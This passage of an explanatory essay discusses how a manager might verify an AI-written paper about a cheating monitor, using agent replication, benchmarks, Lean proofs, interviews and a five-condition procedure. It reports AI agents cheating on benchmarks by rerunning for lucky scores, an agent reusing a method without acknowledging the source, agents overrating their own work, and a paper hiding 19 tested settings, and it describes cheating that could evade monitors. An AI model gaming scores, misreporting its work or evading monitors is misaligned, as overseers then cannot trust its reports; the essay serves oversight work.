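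Rerunning the code repeats any bugs in it, so to catch them somebody has to rebuild the method from its description. The manager would like to give that job to AI agents, but Epoch AI's test suggests that they aren't yet dependable at it. Two newer models had probably seen the human method during training, so they had to implement a known idea instead of inventing one. Fable 5.1 tried and gave up after several negative experiments. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of the method, without acknowledging the source, but still fell short of the original result. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper.

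This evidence comes from only one method, but it shows why an agent's failure to replicate a result may be only weak evidence against it. Suppose an agent reproduces 60% of real results and appears to reproduce 10% of false ones. The monitor paper has a 25% chance of being sound after the specialists approve it.

| | Chance that the paper is sound after a success | Chance after a failure |
|---|---|---|
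| Agent that reproduces 60% of real results | 67% | 13% |
| Agent that reproduces 95% of real results | 76% | 2% |

The figures for the agents are invented, but the manager could measure real ones by asking an agent to replicate results she already knows to be true or false. She should also choose a replicating agent built on a different model from the one that wrote the paper, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistake.

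### Scoring against a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule. If research aims to improve a benchmark score, an overseer can measure success without reading the paper or knowing its author. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, published by Anthropic in August 2026) applies this approach to AI safety research. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

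The agents optimised three to five benchmarks for each behaviour. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that achieved 60% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on the third would have an arithmetic mean of 40% but an overall score of 0. The agents therefore couldn't make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing well on another.

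Chen and colleagues added other checks to this score. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, which the system locked so that the agent couldn't change the explanation after seeing the result. One AI monitor read the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another checked that the code did what the short paper described. The researchers also hid one further benchmark for each behaviour from the agents. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks.

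The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven behaviours for which the researchers had proposed ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the agents. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so the hidden benchmarks are better evidence that the methods work.

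A separate review of the agents' transcripts found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same method hoping to get a higher score by chance, as the models in Epoch AI's test did. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these 39 attempts. The researchers add that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The benchmarks' pass/fail results still left out a consistent drop in instruction following. The researchers tested each model's knowledge, mathematics and ability to follow instructions to check that training hadn't damaged its general abilities. The reported methods lowered the instruction-following score for all ten behaviours, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. All ten passed anyway, because with so few test questions the check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

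Methods with similar benchmark scores can also differ in ways the benchmarks don't measure. In an extra experiment, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as novel. These scored at least as well on the benchmarks as the usual methods. In open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the novel method for reducing power seeking did much better than the usual one, but the novel method for reducing flattery did worse.

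More importantly, researchers can build a benchmark only for a failure they already know about. Chen and colleagues identify this as a problem for more capable models, which may fail in ways that were absent or trivial in earlier ones. Building good benchmarks also takes human effort. The researchers inspected about 25 examples and 25 responses by hand for every candidate benchmark, whereas running an agent cost about $4 an hour.

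### Machine-checked proofs

The proof checker Lean comes closest to a perfect source-blind judge, because clear prose or a famous author can't influence it. But it checks only the steps of an argument, and a person still reviews the assumptions in the system that Medvedev and colleagues described in 2026.

That person also has to make sure that the formal statement means what the authors intended. Suppose the agents define a monitor's miss rate as missed attempts divided by all attempts, and prove in Lean that it stays below 10% on every test set of a certain kind. If a mistake in the definitions left every such test set empty, the miss rate would be 0 ÷ 0. Lean's mathematical library defines any number divided by zero as zero, so Lean would accept the proof, even though the theorem would show nothing about how well the monitor works.

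Formal proof therefore reduces how much a specialist has to read, perhaps to just the definitions and the final statement, which can be much shorter than the proof. He can check these without knowing the source, but he needs to know the subject well enough to notice a wrong definition. He must also decide whether the theorem matters, since a correct proof can establish something trivial.

Formalizing an argument takes work, and for much of the monitor paper it would be pointless, because no proof can establish how often a monitor catches real attempts at cheating. But if the agents claimed a statistical guarantee, such as a limit on the miss rate under certain assumptions about the attempts, Lean could check the derivation, and the specialists would only need to debate the assumptions.

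### Questioning the author

Human researchers can usually explain work they did themselves and often struggle to explain work they didn't do. In 2026 the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) tried author interviews on ten submissions. That is too few to show how often an interview exposes a problem, but the idea is reasonable for people, and examiners of doctoral theses have long relied on it.

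The same interview would reveal much less about an AI author. A language model can explain a paper fluently whether it wrote the paper or only read it. Suppose 95% of models that had done the work gave a good explanation, and so did 90% of models that had only read the paper. A good explanation would then multiply the odds that the model did the work by less than 1.1.

It is also unclear whom the manager would be questioning. In Chen and colleagues' system, an agent started each round of work in a new session and relied on a file of notes about what it had tried. If the monitor project worked like this, a copy of the model would answer her questions after reading the notes, which she could also read herself.

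The answers may be unreliable even when the model is not trying to deceive anyone. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite research showing that a model's stated reasoning need not match the process behind its answer, and that research agents may defend a mechanism that their own data contradict. Agents also tend to overrate their own work. In *Into the Unknown*, they were too lenient in 58 of 64 self-assessments, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026).

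Questions are more useful if the manager can check the answers against other evidence. She could ask how the agents chose the monitor's setting and compare the reply with the log. If the reply omitted the other 19 settings, she would have reason to distrust the rest of the paper. She could also ask for a prediction, such as how many of 50 new attempts the monitor will catch if the cheating model splits its actions across several files, and then run the test. A correct prediction is some evidence that the agents understand their monitor, however well or badly they explain it. Both questions are quick to ask, but checking the answer to the second requires an experiment.

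### A procedure for the monitor paper

Before any agent began, the scientists who worked with Lee and colleagues wrote down what a successful paper would have to establish. The manager can do the same, so that nobody can loosen the criteria after seeing an attractive result. She plans to let the monitor replace the human check only if five conditions hold.

| Condition | Who checks it | What they see |
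|---|---|---|
| The methods suit the question, and the conclusion follows from the reported results | Three specialists, separately | The text, without its source |
| Each important number comes from the run named in the paper | A program, then an engineer | The text and the result files |
| The paper mentions every run that bears on the conclusion | An AI auditor, then an engineer | Logs and code, without names |
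| The monitor catches at least 90% of 400 new attempts | An engineer from outside the project | The monitor and the new attempts |
| The new attempts resemble those a later model would make | The three specialists, separately | All of the above |

The specialists can judge the first condition blind, and they should record their verdicts before anyone opens the logs. Suppose all three approve, and the program then certifies a quarter of the paper's numbers. Nobody has time to trace all the rest, so the engineer traces only the eight that the conclusion depends on. Seven are correct, but the eighth, the rate of false alarms, comes from an earlier version of the monitor, and the correct figure is slightly worse.

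For the third condition, the manager first checks that the AI auditor opened every log file. The auditor's report lists 20 settings, all tested on the same 100 attempts, and the engineer confirms this in the code. The three approvals now count for much less because the specialists believed they were reading about one test. The result might still be right, so the engineer goes ahead with the new attempts, which another team collected by giving current models chances to cheat.

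The monitor catches 343 of the 400, or 86%, and its true rate is probably between 82% and 89%. The monitor fails the fourth condition, so the human check stays. If the manager hadn't fixed the threshold in advance, someone would probably have argued that 86% was close enough.

If the monitor had caught 368, the decision would have depended on the fifth condition. Suppose the three specialists gave estimates of 80%, 60% and 30% for the chance that a later model's cheating will resemble the new attempts. The average, 57%, would be less useful to the manager than the third specialist's reasons. If that specialist expects later models to spread their cheating over several days, the team can collect attempts of that kind and the engineer can test the monitor on them. This experiment would settle part of the disagreement. The manager would still have only the specialists' opinions about kinds of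 cheating that none of them can describe.
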